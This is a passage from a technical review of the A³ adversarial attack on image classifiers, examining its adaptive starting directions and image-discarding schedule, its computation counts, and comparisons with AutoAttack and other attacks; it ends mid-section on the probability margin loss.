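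A difference of 0.10 points on one model could be due to chance. When Tashiro and colleagues repeated the same ODI attack five times, the results for a single setting varied by up to 0.12 points, even with 20 restarts. But ADI came out ahead on all 11 models, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 2,000 if ADI and ODI were equally strong. The small gain is therefore probably real, although its size on any one model is uncertain.

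Reversing ADI's directions hurt the attack far more than ADI helped it. On adversarial interpolation, reversed ADI was 12.95 points worse than ODI. One reason may be that ODI already finds a good direction by chance. Suppose an attack on an image succeeds whenever the true-class weight has the right sign, and each restart draws new weights. ODI gets the sign right half the time, so all five restarts fail for only 1 image in 32. Reversed ADI has one random restart, then four in which the sign is wrong five times out of six, so all five fail for about 1 image in 4. ADI can therefore improve little on ODI over five restarts, and it should help most when there are only one or two.

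The comparison with ODI also mixes two changes, because ADI adjusts both the signs and the sizes of the weights. It makes the true-class weight smaller, with an average size of about 0.22 instead of 0.5, and always gives one wrong class a large weight. These size changes might help even with random signs, but Liu and colleagues did not test that combination. The comparison with reversed ADI is cleaner because the two versions differ only in their signs. In that comparison, the signs matter a great deal on the four models at the bottom of the table and account for a difference of 0.18 points on the first model.

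The reversal also helps show what the positions stand for. On the manifold-regularised model, the average weight over all ten positions is within 0.01 of zero, whichever wrong class the image ended in. If ADI added up the weights by fixed class, each class would hold every position for some images, so the sums would mostly cancel and their signs would be close to arbitrary. Reversing the signs should then make little difference, but it made a difference of 17 points. Unless particular classes have strong biases of their own, A³ must be keeping a separate sum for the true class, as the supplement does.

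### Learning from the images that broke first

ADI learns only from images that the attack broke in the first restart and applies the result to the rest, which may be a different kind of image. An image that breaks from almost any start contributes a nearly random direction. The remaining images may have resisted the first restart because typical directions don't work on them.

On ordinary models, nearly all breakable images are of the easy kind. On the TRADES model, for example, plain PGD with random noise broke 97% of the images that A³ broke. ADI can learn little from the directions that succeeded on such images, which fits the near-zero averages for the true class. On the adversarial interpolation model, plain PGD broke only 44% of the images that A³ broke. Success there depends much more on the start, so ADI can learn more from the directions that succeeded.

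The reversal experiment gives some evidence about the images that survive the first restart. That restart is the same kind of random search in ODI and ADI, so any systematic difference between the two must come from later restarts, which attack only the surviving images. ADI broke more of those images on every model, so the directions it learned from easy images on balance helped with harder ones, or at least did no net harm.

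ADI could still fail on some images that ODI would break. When the sign for the true class is negative, ADI never gives that class a weight above 0.1, whereas ODI does so 45% of the time. If an image breaks only after the true class's score is pushed up strongly, ADI could not break it after the first restart unless the other weights happened to have the same effect. The final count shows only the net effect of such gains and losses.

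Liu and colleagues' published averages don't resolve this, because they pool successes from all 50 restarts, while ADI uses only the first. A direct check would compare the signs after the first restart with the directions that succeeded in later restarts, for example from the tenth onward. ADI could also keep updating its signs as attacks succeed on harder images, but the published algorithm keeps them fixed.

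The learned directions are also less reliable when there are few test images. Weights between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the average of n of them has a random error of about 0.58/√n. To tell a true bias of 0.25 from zero with reasonable confidence (an error no larger than half the bias), ADI needs about 20 successes, and for a bias of 0.05 it needs over 500. A full CIFAR-10 test usually produces thousands of successes in the first restart, but a quick test on 100 images might produce only 30 or 40, and on an ordinary model the learned signs would then be little better than random. If no run succeeds, every sum is zero and the rule as printed doesn't define a direction.

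### Variety without restarts

ADI can be added to other attacks that use restarts, but restarts may not be the best source of variety. Some two-stage attacks start their second stage where a quick first stage ended. Another approach makes a single run explore more.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, took the second route. They measured variety by how often the leading wrong class changes in the course of a run. Their attack, ReACG, builds on the conjugate gradient method, which combines the current gradient g(k) with the previous search direction s(k−1):

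s(k) = g(k) + β(k) · s(k−1).

The attack then steps along the sign of s(k). In the earlier version, the coefficient β sometimes reached about 500, so the previous direction outweighed the new gradient and the search kept moving the same way. When β is too large, ReACG recalculates it from gradients scaled to length one. It also waits longer before it first checks whether to halve its step size, which keeps successive points further apart.

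With the margin loss, ReACG lowered robust accuracy on ten ImageNet models by 0.5 to 1.0 points more than APGD, which AutoAttack uses. Yamamura and colleagues compared three attacks on 30 models, and ReACG was the strongest on more than 90% of them. One exception was a CIFAR-10 defence that combines two networks, where APGD lowered robust accuracy to 69.42% and ReACG to 70.10%.

Yamamura likewise reports in *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency* that restarts add only limited variety, and proposes using several search directions and loss functions instead. When combined with targeted runs, this approach outperformed other recent attacks on about 88% of 41 convolutional models and on all ten models with newer designs.

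Neither method needs data from a first round of successful attacks, so neither depends on easy images being representative of hard ones. Both can still be used with ADI, because ADI acts before the attack begins and the conjugate gradient attack can also use restarts.

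## How does it decide which images to give up on?

Each restart may break more of the surviving images, but it also repeats the full attack on images that will never break. A³ therefore drops some of the survivors before each new restart, using a rule that Liu and colleagues call online statistics-based discarding (OSD). The rule ranks the survivors by margin loss and drops those with the lowest values.

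A margin loss of −0.2 means that the attack brought some wrong class within 0.2 of the true one, while at −5 no wrong class came close. OSD relies on the assumption that a later run is more likely to succeed on an image at −0.2 than on one at −5.

### The schedule

Two formulas set how many images OSD drops and how long A³ attacks the rest. With r = 0 for the first restart, they are:

share of survivors dropped = φ + r · ι

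attack steps for each remaining image = γ + r · ν

The discard rate starts at φ = 0 and rises by ι = 0.1 per restart until it reaches 0.9, then by 0.035 per restart until it reaches 0.97. The first run has γ = 25 attack steps, and each later run has ν = 5 more than the one before, up to a maximum of 50. Seven initialization steps precede every run.

These settings imply 12 restarts. The table shows the computation each restart requires for a group of images that never break, assuming one backward pass per step. The last column divides each restart's total passes by the number of images in the original group, including those already dropped.

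| Restart | Dropped | Attack steps | Backward passes per remaining image | Average over the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25 | 32 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 30 | 37 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 20% | 35 | 42 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 30% | 40 | 47 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 40% | 45 | 52 | 31.2 |
| 6 | 50% | 50 | 57 | 28.5 |
| 7 | 60% | 50 | 57 | 22.8 |
| 8 | 70% | 50 | 57 | 17.1 |
| 9 | 80% | 50 | 57 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 50 | 57 | 5.7 |
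| 11 | 93.5% | 50 | 57 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 97% | 50 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 525 | 609 | 254 |

Without discarding, every image would take 609 backward passes. Discarding cuts the average by 58%, to about 254. AutoAttack makes about 1,900 backward passes on an image that survives, so A³'s short runs would save more than discarding does.

An image in the lowest tenth after the first restart gets 32 passes, while one that stays in the top 3% throughout gets 609.

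### The published counts are higher

Liu and colleagues' own counts don't match this schedule. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in their comparison, A³ made 2.20 million backward passes and 6,578 images survived. That is about 334 passes per surviving image, or 80 more than the schedule implies.

The passes used on images that A³ broke can't explain the gap. In the *Supplementary Material* on A³, one MNIST model also has about 334 backward passes per survivor, and A³ broke only 295 of its images. Each of those images would have needed about 2,600 passes to account for the difference, but the schedule allows at most 609. All six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models in the supplement have between 334 and 337 passes per survivor, which suggests that A³ followed a fixed schedule slightly different from the published one.

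The gap would be wider if OSD's discard rate applied to the images still remaining instead of the original group, because the average would then be only about 148 passes. Each additional restart at the final rate of 0.97 would add only 1.7 passes, so closing the gap would take nearly 50 more restarts.

The counts deviate further on other models. On the defended ImageNet models, the supplement's counts come to about 690 to 890 backward passes per surviving image. On the adversarial interpolation model, A³ averaged 612 passes per attacked image, including the images it broke. That is more than the 12 restarts would take even if no image broke and OSD dropped nothing.

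The published settings therefore can't fully describe what A³ did in these tests. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the code that Liu and colleagues released may explain it.

### Does a low loss mean a hard image?

Liu and colleagues based OSD on an experiment with five adversarially trained models. They first attacked every image with ODI for 2,000 iterations, calling an image "easy" if the attack succeeded and "hard" if it didn't. They then attacked the images again and recorded how the easy ones ranked by loss. After 100 iterations, the easy images ranked in the top 60%. Later they ranked in the top 5%, and eventually in the top 0.1%.

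The schedule roughly follows these numbers. By the end of the third restart, an image has gone through 111 steps, and OSD then keeps the top 70%, which is slightly more cautious than the 60% in the experiment.

But the later figures may overstate how useful the loss is. A broken image has a positive loss, so it ranks above every survivor by definition. If broken images stayed in the ranking, the easy ones would already be at the top. For OSD to work, the loss has to distinguish current survivors that will break later from those that won't.

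The experiment also used ODI to decide which images were hard. An image that only a different kind of attack could break would have counted as hard, so the experiment can't show whether OSD drops such images. The five models included none of the four on which starting directions mattered most, such as feature scattering and adversarial interpolation.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) provides independent evidence that an image's loss predicts how much work is needed to break it. It considers an attacker who sees only a model's scores and wants to break as many images as possible with few queries. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, breaking ten out of 1,000 images took about 25,000 queries in random order. Ordering the images by loss, starting with those closest to misclassification, reduced this to 1,070 queries, most of which were presumably used to measure each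 image's loss once. Breaking 100 images took about 262,000 queries in random order and 3,500 in order of loss. An attacker who knew the best order in advance would have needed 2,002.

This result is strong, but it applies to the images ranked easiest to break. OSD makes its mistakes at the other end of the ranking, where a few images that are hard to break are mixed in with many that can't be broken.

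The loss was much less useful on an undefended ImageNet model. In a targeted attack on 100 images, the first success took about 32,500 queries when the images were attacked in order of loss and 22,200 when they were attacked in random order. Ordering by loss helped over a longer attack, reducing the queries needed for ten successes from about 421,000 to 258,000. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* suggests that ImageNet models overfit to natural images, so the loss on an unaltered image is a poor guide to how many queries an attack will need. The ranking improved when the attack began from images already altered to fool other models. This supports the approach of OSD, which measures the loss after an attack has already tried to raise it.

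### When can a cut-off on the loss work?

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give an exact condition for ranking unaltered images this way. They use the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, which for a correctly classified image equals the margin loss with its sign reversed. They call a model margin-consistent if images closer to the decision boundary always have smaller logit margins.

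They prove that a cut-off on the logit margin can perfectly separate breakable from unbreakable images at every radius if and only if the model is margin-consistent. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that one image is closer to the boundary than another but has a larger logit margin. At any radius between their distances, the first image is breakable and the second isn't. Any cut-off that drops the second image also drops the first, because the first has a larger margin.

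An evaluator who uses only one radius needs less than this. The ranking only has to place every breakable image above every unbreakable one. Mistakes in the order within either group don't cause any wrong discards.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested how close real models, mostly from RobustBench, come to margin consistency. They used FAB to estimate each image's distance to the boundary, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit margin. On most models the two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of up to 0.86. Even at 0.86, the logit margins put about one pair of images in 14 in the wrong order.

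FAB may overestimate some distances, so Ngnawé and colleagues checked its results by comparing the share of images it placed beyond the usual radius with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

Two CIFAR-10 models had much weaker correlations, and the logit margin was a poor way to find vulnerable images on both. Both were trained with methods that aim to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Liu and colleagues also tested one of these methods, max-margin adversarial training. A³ still reduced that defence's robust accuracy to 41.27%, slightly below AutoAttack's 41.51%. A poor ranking of the unaltered images therefore doesn't necessarily make the final result worse, perhaps because OSD ranks the images again after each attack.

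### How a breakable image can rank last

The loss after a failed run shows how far that run got, which may be very different from how far a better run could get. Suppose that four images survive the first restart:

| Image | Loss after the first restart | Highest loss anywhere in the ball | Breakable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | −0.8 | −0.1 | No |
| C | −1.5 | −0.9 | No |
| D | −4.0 | 0.5 | Yes |

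An evaluator would see only the first column of losses. On image D, the loss is almost flat at −4 across most of the ball and rises steeply in one small region. A run that starts outside this region has no useful gradient to follow, so it ends about where it began.

If D's loss is in the lowest tenth of the whole test set, OSD drops it before the second restart. A³ keeps attacking the other three images and eventually breaks A. It reports that three of the four images are robust, although only two are.

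Suppose one starting point in 20 lies in the region where D's loss rises. Eleven more runs would then have had about a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of finding an adversarial example, but dropping D reduces that chance to zero.

Flat losses of this kind are one form of gradient masking, so OSD's ranking is least reliable on the models that are already hardest to test. The two adaptive choices can also conflict on these models. OSD drops a tenth of the survivors before ADI starts using its learned directions, so the dropped images get only one run, from a random direction. If that direction was a bad one for the model, the loss may be low because of the bad start rather than because the image is hard to attack.

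A fixed discard rate makes this problem worse on a model whose images break slowly. On the adversarial interpolation model, A³'s results show that at least 46% of the images that survived ordinary PGD were breakable. If the first few restarts of A³ left a similar share of breakable images, OSD would need an almost perfect ranking to drop half the survivors by the sixth restart without discarding any breakable ones.

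A³ did reach a slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on that model, 36.21% against 36.45%. But it used more computation there than the published schedule allows, so the result doesn't show that the schedule is safe on such models.

### What a wrong discard does to the result

A³ counts a dropped image as correctly classified, so its reported accuracy remains an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, however badly it ranks the images. In a test set of 10,000 images, each dropped image that further runs would have broken makes the reported figure 0.01 percentage points too high.

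This error may be worth accepting if the steps OSD saves break more images elsewhere. Wang accepted a similar tradeoff when shortening AutoAttack's runs. Vulnerable images often break early, and extra steps achieve little on robust ones, but Wang acknowledges that shorter runs miss some borderline images.

The trade is much worse for someone who wants to know about a particular image. A³ reports a photograph in the lowest tenth as robust after a single run of 25 attack steps, whereas AutoAttack would have run four attacks on it. A³ also makes the fewest attempts on the images it ranks as safest, so a list of the images that survive it is a poor source of images that the model can be trusted to classify correctly under attack.

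An evaluator could check the discards by running a longer attack on a random sample of them. This would reveal a serious failure but not a small one. If the longer attack broke none of 300 sampled images, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it would break at most about 1% of all the discarded images. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, where the schedule would drop about 6,400 survivors, 1% would be 64 images, or 0.64 percentage points of robust accuracy. Strong attacks on such models often differ by less than that.

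### Stopping weak candidates early

OSD closely resembles successive halving, a general method for finding the best of many candidates with a limited budget. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used it to choose the settings with which to train a machine learning model. The method trains a model with each candidate setting for a short time and drops the worse half. It then trains the remaining models for longer, and repeats this until one is left. (In their search for defence-specific attacks, Yao and colleagues apply the same idea to candidate attacks instead of images.)

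Successive halving gives each round an equal part of the budget, so each remaining candidate gets more computation as the number of candidates falls. The first five restarts of A³ follow almost the same pattern. As the last column of the schedule shows, each takes between 31 and 34 passes per image in the original group, because the longer runs make up for the smaller number of images. From the sixth restart on, the runs stop getting longer, so each restart takes less computation than the one before.

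Jamieson and Talwalkar also show why stopping early is always a gamble. They assume that each candidate's loss approaches some final value, but that nobody knows how quickly. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any candidate's loss can still be from its final value after t steps. Comparing two candidates is safe once

γ(t) < ½ × (difference between their final losses).

Before that point, the candidate that looks worse may turn out to be better. Since γ is unknown, poor performance can never rule a candidate out for certain. The best loss an attack has found on an image behaves similarly, since it never falls as the attack goes on and nobody knows when it will stop rising. Image D in the example is an extreme case of a slow start.

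Successive halving does have a fallback guarantee. If n candidates share a budget of B steps equally, the final loss of the one chosen is at most 2γ(B/n) worse than the best. For successive halving, with k equal to log₂ n rounded up, the limit is

2k · γ(B/(nk)).

With 1,000 candidates, k is 10, so the limit is ten times what equal sharing would guarantee with a tenth of the budget. Jamieson and Talwalkar describe this as only a safeguard, and in their experiments successive halving was often about ten times faster than equal sharing.

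The guarantee doesn't carry over to OSD, because the two methods have different goals. Someone choosing training settings needs only one good candidate, so dropping the second-best of a thousand does no harm. But an evaluator has to find every breakable image, and each one that A³ drops makes the reported accuracy too high, even if A³ breaks all the others.

A cut-off on the loss would let the number of discarded images vary by model. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use such a rule in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, for an attack with five restarts. After the first restart, they retry an image only if its margin in the previous attempt was below 0.05, which presumably means the true class led by less than that. The rule is stricter than OSD's, but it follows a longer search, with up to 150 steps towards each of several wrong classes. The attack broke more images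 than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, so on those 95, any breakable images the cut-off discarded were too few to cancel the attack's advantage.

However, a fixed cut-off on raw logits is sensitive to their scale. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten would leave its decisions unchanged but make every margin ten times larger, so the attack would retry far fewer images. This rescaling would not affect OSD's ranking.

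## How much cheaper and stronger were the adaptive choices in tests?

Across 47 defended models, A³ made fewer passes than AutoAttack by an average factor of 10.4 for forward passes and 5.4 for backward passes, and it broke roughly ten more images in every 10,000. Robust accuracy was lower under A³ than under AutoAttack on every model. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models under ℓ∞, using one published setting of A³ for all of them.

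They also ran two attacks that need less computation, PGD from random noise and PGD with ODI starts, giving each image four restarts of 25 steps. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for eight of the models. Its last two columns show how many passes AutoAttack made for each pass A³ made.

| Defence | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A³ | Forward saving | Backward saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
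| Most robust CIFAR-10 model | 66.75 | 66.06 | 65.88 | 65.78 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| TRADES | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Early stopping, CIFAR-100 | 20.15 | 19.39 | 18.95 | 18.90 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.78 | 42.42 | 41.51 | 41.27 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| Feature scattering | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
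| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.04 | 43.15 | 34.22 | 34.00 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Manifold regularisation | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

A³ used more computation than PGD and ODI in this comparison. It averaged about 334 backward passes per surviving image on the first model, while PGD and ODI each took about 100 steps. On two ordinary models not in the table, 100 steps of ODI were enough to beat AutoAttack, by 0.05 and 0.09 percentage points.

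### Why the forward saving is larger

Most of the difference comes from Square Attack's forward-only queries, which have no equivalent in A³. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, they accounted for about 32.9 million of AutoAttack's 51.2 million forward passes. Without them, A³ would reduce forward passes on this model by about 4-fold instead of 11-fold. That is less than its reduction in backward passes, because A³ makes about two forward passes for every backward pass.

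The manifold-regularised model shows the same effect in the opposite case. Only 135 images survived AutoAttack, so Square Attack had few left to attack, and A³ saved more backward passes than forward passes.

Liu and colleagues' headline tenfold speed-up is therefore a reduction in forward passes. They counted passes rather than seconds. The speed-up in time should lie between the two ratios if a pass takes equally long in both attacks. Pan and colleagues put AutoAttack's running time on one data-centre graphics card at 114.6 hours for the model that then led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. If A³ saved as much on that model as on other ordinary models, it would take between 10 and 20 hours.

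Pan and colleagues also counted AutoAttack's passes on some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. The two teams' counts for the CIFAR-10 models were within about 5% of each other, so the AutoAttack counts in the comparison look sound.

### Where the saving shrinks

On CIFAR-10, the saving in forward passes was between 10.5-fold and 11.9-fold for the 31 models outside the last four rows of the table. On CIFAR-100, it was between 9.3-fold and 11.8-fold. The average of 10.4 also includes the models in those last four rows, which probably mask their gradients and had clearly different savings.

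Three of those four (feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning) had a large effect on the total. They accounted for nearly a fifth of A³'s forward passes on the 47 models, but only 5% of AutoAttack's. Across all 47 models, AutoAttack made 9.7 times as many forward passes as A³, slightly below the average of the ratios for individual models.

The saving was also smaller on ImageNet. The *Supplementary Material* on A³ reports results for seven adversarially trained ImageNet models, each tested on 5,000 images, some under ℓ∞ and some under ℓ2. Forward passes fell by a factor of 4.5 to 5.7, and backward passes by a factor of just under three.

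A³ saved the most computation on an undefended ImageNet model, where it used 20 times fewer forward passes and 78 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. It made only about 1.3 backward passes per image, so unlike AutoAttack's first attack, it must be checking for success after every step, including the initialization steps, and stopping as soon as it succeeds.

### Could one schedule produce these counts?

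AutoAttack uses nearly the same amount of computation per surviving image on all the defended models except the manifold-regularised one, where broken images took most of the forward passes. Differences in the saving among the other models therefore come from how much computation A³ uses, which the table shows. An attacked image is one that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | AutoAttack: forward per survivor | A³: forward per survivor | A³: backward per attacked image |
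|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model | 7,772 | 683 | 241 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 7,913 | 685 | 210 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 3,035 | 605 |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 8,230 | 3,096 | 612 |
| WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 7,944 | 1,401 | 383 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7,984 | 1,558 | 363 |

The published schedule allows at most about 254 backward passes per attacked image on average, so it can't have produced some of the counts in the table. The counts for both ImageNet models exceed that limit by more than 40%, and the count for the feature scattering model is 2.4 times the limit.

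A³ must therefore have used more restarts, run longer ones or discarded fewer images on some models, following a rule not given in the paper. The rule might be the same for every model and depend on the attack's progress, for example by continuing while restarts still break new images. In that case, the claim of "one setting for all models" would still be true, but the printed numbers would be only part of that setting.

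A version of A³ rebuilt from the schedule printed in the paper would take fewer passes on feature scattering than the table lists, and might also break fewer images.

### What ten images are worth

The average gain over AutoAttack was about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images in a test set of 10,000. On half of the 47 models it was 0.09 points or less. The smallest gain was 0.02 points, and the largest was 0.46, on the manifold-regularised model. That model still classified 135 images correctly under AutoAttack but only 89 under A³, about a third fewer.

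Outside the main comparison, the gains were usually smaller. The counts below follow from the accuracies in the supplement.

| Test | Models | Additional images broken by A³ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 5,000 images | 3 | 1, 1 and 7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 5,000 images | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 10,000 images | 4 | 1, 1, 2 and 4 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 10,000 images | 2 | 3 and 5 |

The model with no gain was a VGG16 network on ImageNet, where both attacks ended at 29.62%. On these 13 models, A³ is better described as an attack of about the same strength that needs less computation.

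Even on the main 47 models, the additional successes hardly affect how defences compare. A³ lowered most accuracies by similar amounts, and only two neighbouring models changed places. One led the other by two images under AutoAttack and trailed it by two under A³. For comparison, a robust accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of test images alone.

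Each additional broken image is still a proven weakness. The gain is also unlikely to be luck, since A³ did better on all 47 models. Pan and colleagues checked for luck with their own attack, which broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed on one CIFAR-10 model. They reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them, and its average success rate over all 18 was 12.56%, so another run would be expected to break only two or three. A³ may have found different images, but a gap of this size can reflect real differences between searches.

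The ten-image difference is also a net figure. For example, A³ could have broken 15 images that AutoAttack missed and missed five that AutoAttack broke. Liu and colleagues report only the totals, so accuracy after running both attacks could be lower than after either one alone.

### Cost at equal strength

For four of the models, Liu and colleagues plotted the share of images still classified correctly against the number of passes. Unlike the final totals, these curves show how quickly each attack lowers accuracy. The plots cover AutoAttack, the full A³, and a version of A³ that uses adaptive starts (ADI) but no discarding (OSD).

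On all four models, AutoAttack took more passes to reach the same accuracy than A³ did, with or without discarding. The two versions of A³ began to differ late in the test. The version without discarding, like AutoAttack, needed many more passes for the last few successes, while the full A³ reached them sooner. Discarding should help most at this stage, because nearly all the remaining images are ones that no attack will break.

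The curves are a little unfair to AutoAttack in the middle of the test. It finishes each attack on all the remaining images before starting the next, and that order wasn't designed to give the best result if an evaluator stops halfway.

### Adding the two rules to other attacks

Liu and colleagues also added ADI and OSD to four existing attacks: PGD, I-FGSM (PGD without the random starting noise), PGD with three target classes, and PGD with ODI starts. Each attack had a budget of 500 steps per image, split across five restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for two of the four models they tested. One was trained with feature scattering, and the other with ordinary adversarial training plus correction of the training labels.

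| Attack | Feature scattering: alone | With ADI | With ADI and OSD | Ordinary model: alone | With ADI | With ADI and OSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 55.00 | 38.24 | 36.70 | 54.38 | 53.36 | 53.24 |
| PGD | 52.98 | 38.08 | 36.72 | 54.29 | 53.37 | 53.23 |
| PGD, three targets | 50.92 | 38.41 | 36.74 | 54.08 | 53.69 | 53.34 |
| PGD with ODI | 38.56 | 37.92 | 36.75 | 53.49 | 53.34 | 53.26 |

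On feature scattering, ADI lowered PGD's result by 14.9 percentage points, from 52.98% to 38.08%. Random ODI directions alone lowered it to 38.56%, so about 14.4 of those points came from varying the starts in logit space and about half a point came from the learned signs. Discarding then lowered the result by another 1.36 points, to 36.72%, so on this model choosing which images to attack helped more than learning the directions.

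On models that mask their gradients, an adaptive attack may drop images it could have broken, but in these tests the extra steps for the remaining images more than made up for any losses.

On the ordinary model, both effects were small. The learned signs lowered the result by 0.12 to 0.15 points compared with ODI starts, and discarding lowered PGD's result by another 0.14 points.

The four rows are not fully independent, because adding ADI makes I-FGSM, PGD and PGD with ODI nearly the same attack. Their similar results therefore mostly show that the experiment is repeatable. Targeted PGD is a better test of whether the rules work with other attacks. ADI helped it less on the ordinary model, perhaps because a starting point that raises one class's score does little for an attack aimed at another class.

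None of the combinations quite matched AutoAttack's 36.62% on feature scattering. The full A³ did, with 36.31%, but it averaged more backward passes per attacked image than the combinations had steps.

### A competition on secret models

Liu and colleagues designed A³ using statistics on starting directions and losses from 15 of the defences in the 47-model comparison, so the comparison wasn't a completely fresh test. Better evidence on unfamiliar models comes from a 2021 competition in which their team placed first among 1,681 teams.

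*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which entrants submitted the code of an attack. The organisers ran each attack on adversarially trained models and scored it by the average share of images misclassified. The first stage used 15 known models. The second used 15 secret ones, so that nobody could tune an attack to them, and the final stage tested the leading attacks on the same secret models with 10,000 images from each dataset. An attack could use at most 100 backward and 200 forward passes per image on average.

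The winning attack scored 51.104% in the final stage, against 50.961% for the runner-up. The difference of 0.143 points is about 14 images per model. The top six were all within 0.22 points of each other. The winners also led in both earlier stages, which makes a lucky result less likely.

However, the winning entry differed from the published A³. It used 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps and had to stay within the limit of 100 backward passes. In the later benchmark, A³ averaged between 109 and 552 backward passes per test image on the CIFAR-10 models, so it would have exceeded that limit on every one. The entry did contain early forms of both adaptive rules (a biased version of ODI and the removal of images with a low loss), and its step size shrank during each restart.

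Its rivals made similar choices about where to spend their steps:

- The runner-up began with a ten-step trial on each model, followed by a short targeted attack. If accuracy fell sharply in the targeted part, it used the remaining steps for attacks on nine target classes. Otherwise it continued without a target.
- The third-placed team first attacked each image with a larger radius, such as 2ε, and dropped the images that survived. By its own count, this wrongly dropped only about one image in 10,000.
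- The fifth-placed team made many short restarts and then ran a longer attack from the points with the highest loss. It warned that a high loss after a short run predicts success only to some extent.

The competition therefore supports adaptive budgets in general more than it supports A³'s particular rules. Most of the improvement over plain PGD came from an earlier technique, ODI, which uses random directions in the logits. In the first stage, the fourth-placed team scored 46.18% with plain PGD and 51.76% after adding ODI, a gain of 5.6 points. The team's further improvements raised its score to 52.40%. The winners reached 52.53%, less than one point above PGD with ODI.

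### Independent tests

Independent tests of A³ seem to be rare, and it did poorly in one of the few. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared A³, which they call "AAA", with their own Probability Margin Attack (PMA) on seven CIFAR-10 models. They limited every attack to 100 steps.

One of the seven results for A³ is almost certainly a copying error. For one model, the figures for A³ and a third attack are identical to those for another model, and the 71.27% given for A³ is about three points above plain PGD's figure. Unfortunately, that model is the only one of the seven that Liu and colleagues also tested.

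On the other six models, accuracy under A³ was 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than under PMA and 0.5 to 3.2 points higher than under AutoAttack, so A³ was the weakest of the three attacks on each model. On five of the six, it was also weaker than a single 100-step run of PGD with the margin loss.

The step limit explains part of this. Under the published schedule, 100 steps would cover two complete restarts and most of a third, so A³ would have little time to use its learned directions and almost none to benefit from discarding. Splitting a small number of steps into restarts can itself weaken an attack. When Xie and colleagues divided PMA's 100 steps into five restarts, its result on one model got worse, rising from 67.72% to 68.18%.

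The result is still surprising, because 100 steps with ODI starts beat 100 steps of PGD on nearly every model in Liu and colleagues' tests, and a shortened A³ should behave much like ODI. Xie and colleagues don't explain how they shortened it. Their test is a reason not to use A³ on a very small budget, but it provides little evidence about A³ at its normal length.

Pan and colleagues provide an indirect check of the full-length results. They did not run A³, but they tested their own attack, Constraint Relaxation (CR), on 11 of the same models. CR lets the search temporarily leave the permitted ball. One of the 11 models isn't comparable because the two teams appear to have used slightly different radii. The table shows five of the other ten, with robust accuracy in per cent and the average number of backward passes per test image.

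| Model | AutoAttack accuracy | A³ accuracy | CR accuracy | A³ passes | CR passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model in A³'s test | 65.88 | 65.78 | 65.74 | 220 | 71 |
| Improved data augmentation, CIFAR-10 | 64.25 | 64.19 | 64.18 | 217 | 71 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 60.04 | 59.98 | 59.98 | 201 | 74 |
| Large network, CIFAR-100 | 36.88 | 36.86 | 36.87 | 125 | 54 |
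| Improved data augmentation, smaller network, CIFAR-100 | 32.06 | 32.00 | 31.95 | 110 | 54 |

A³ and CR were within 0.06 points of each other on all ten models. A³ was stronger on six, CR on three, and they tied on one. CR searches differently and comes from a different team, so this agreement supports Liu and colleagues' claim that AutoAttack misses a few breakable images on ordinary models, and that an attack using much less computation can find about as many of them as they reported for A³.

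It also shows that A³ no longer uses unusually little computation. Across the ten models, CR made 30% as many forward passes and 37% as many backward passes as A³, without learning starting directions from earlier successes.

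## Do a better loss function or a planned budget do as well?

A single attack with a better loss function comes within about 0.12 percentage points of AutoAttack on leading defended models, in about 3% of the running time. An ensemble planned in advance usually matches AutoAttack but takes far more computation than A³ when the evaluator needs only one perturbation size.

### Measuring the margin in probabilities

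Xie and colleagues built their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) on a small change to the margin loss. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax formula,

p(i) = exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j), summing over all classes j.

If m is the wrong class with the highest probability, the probability margin loss is

PM = p(m) − p(y).

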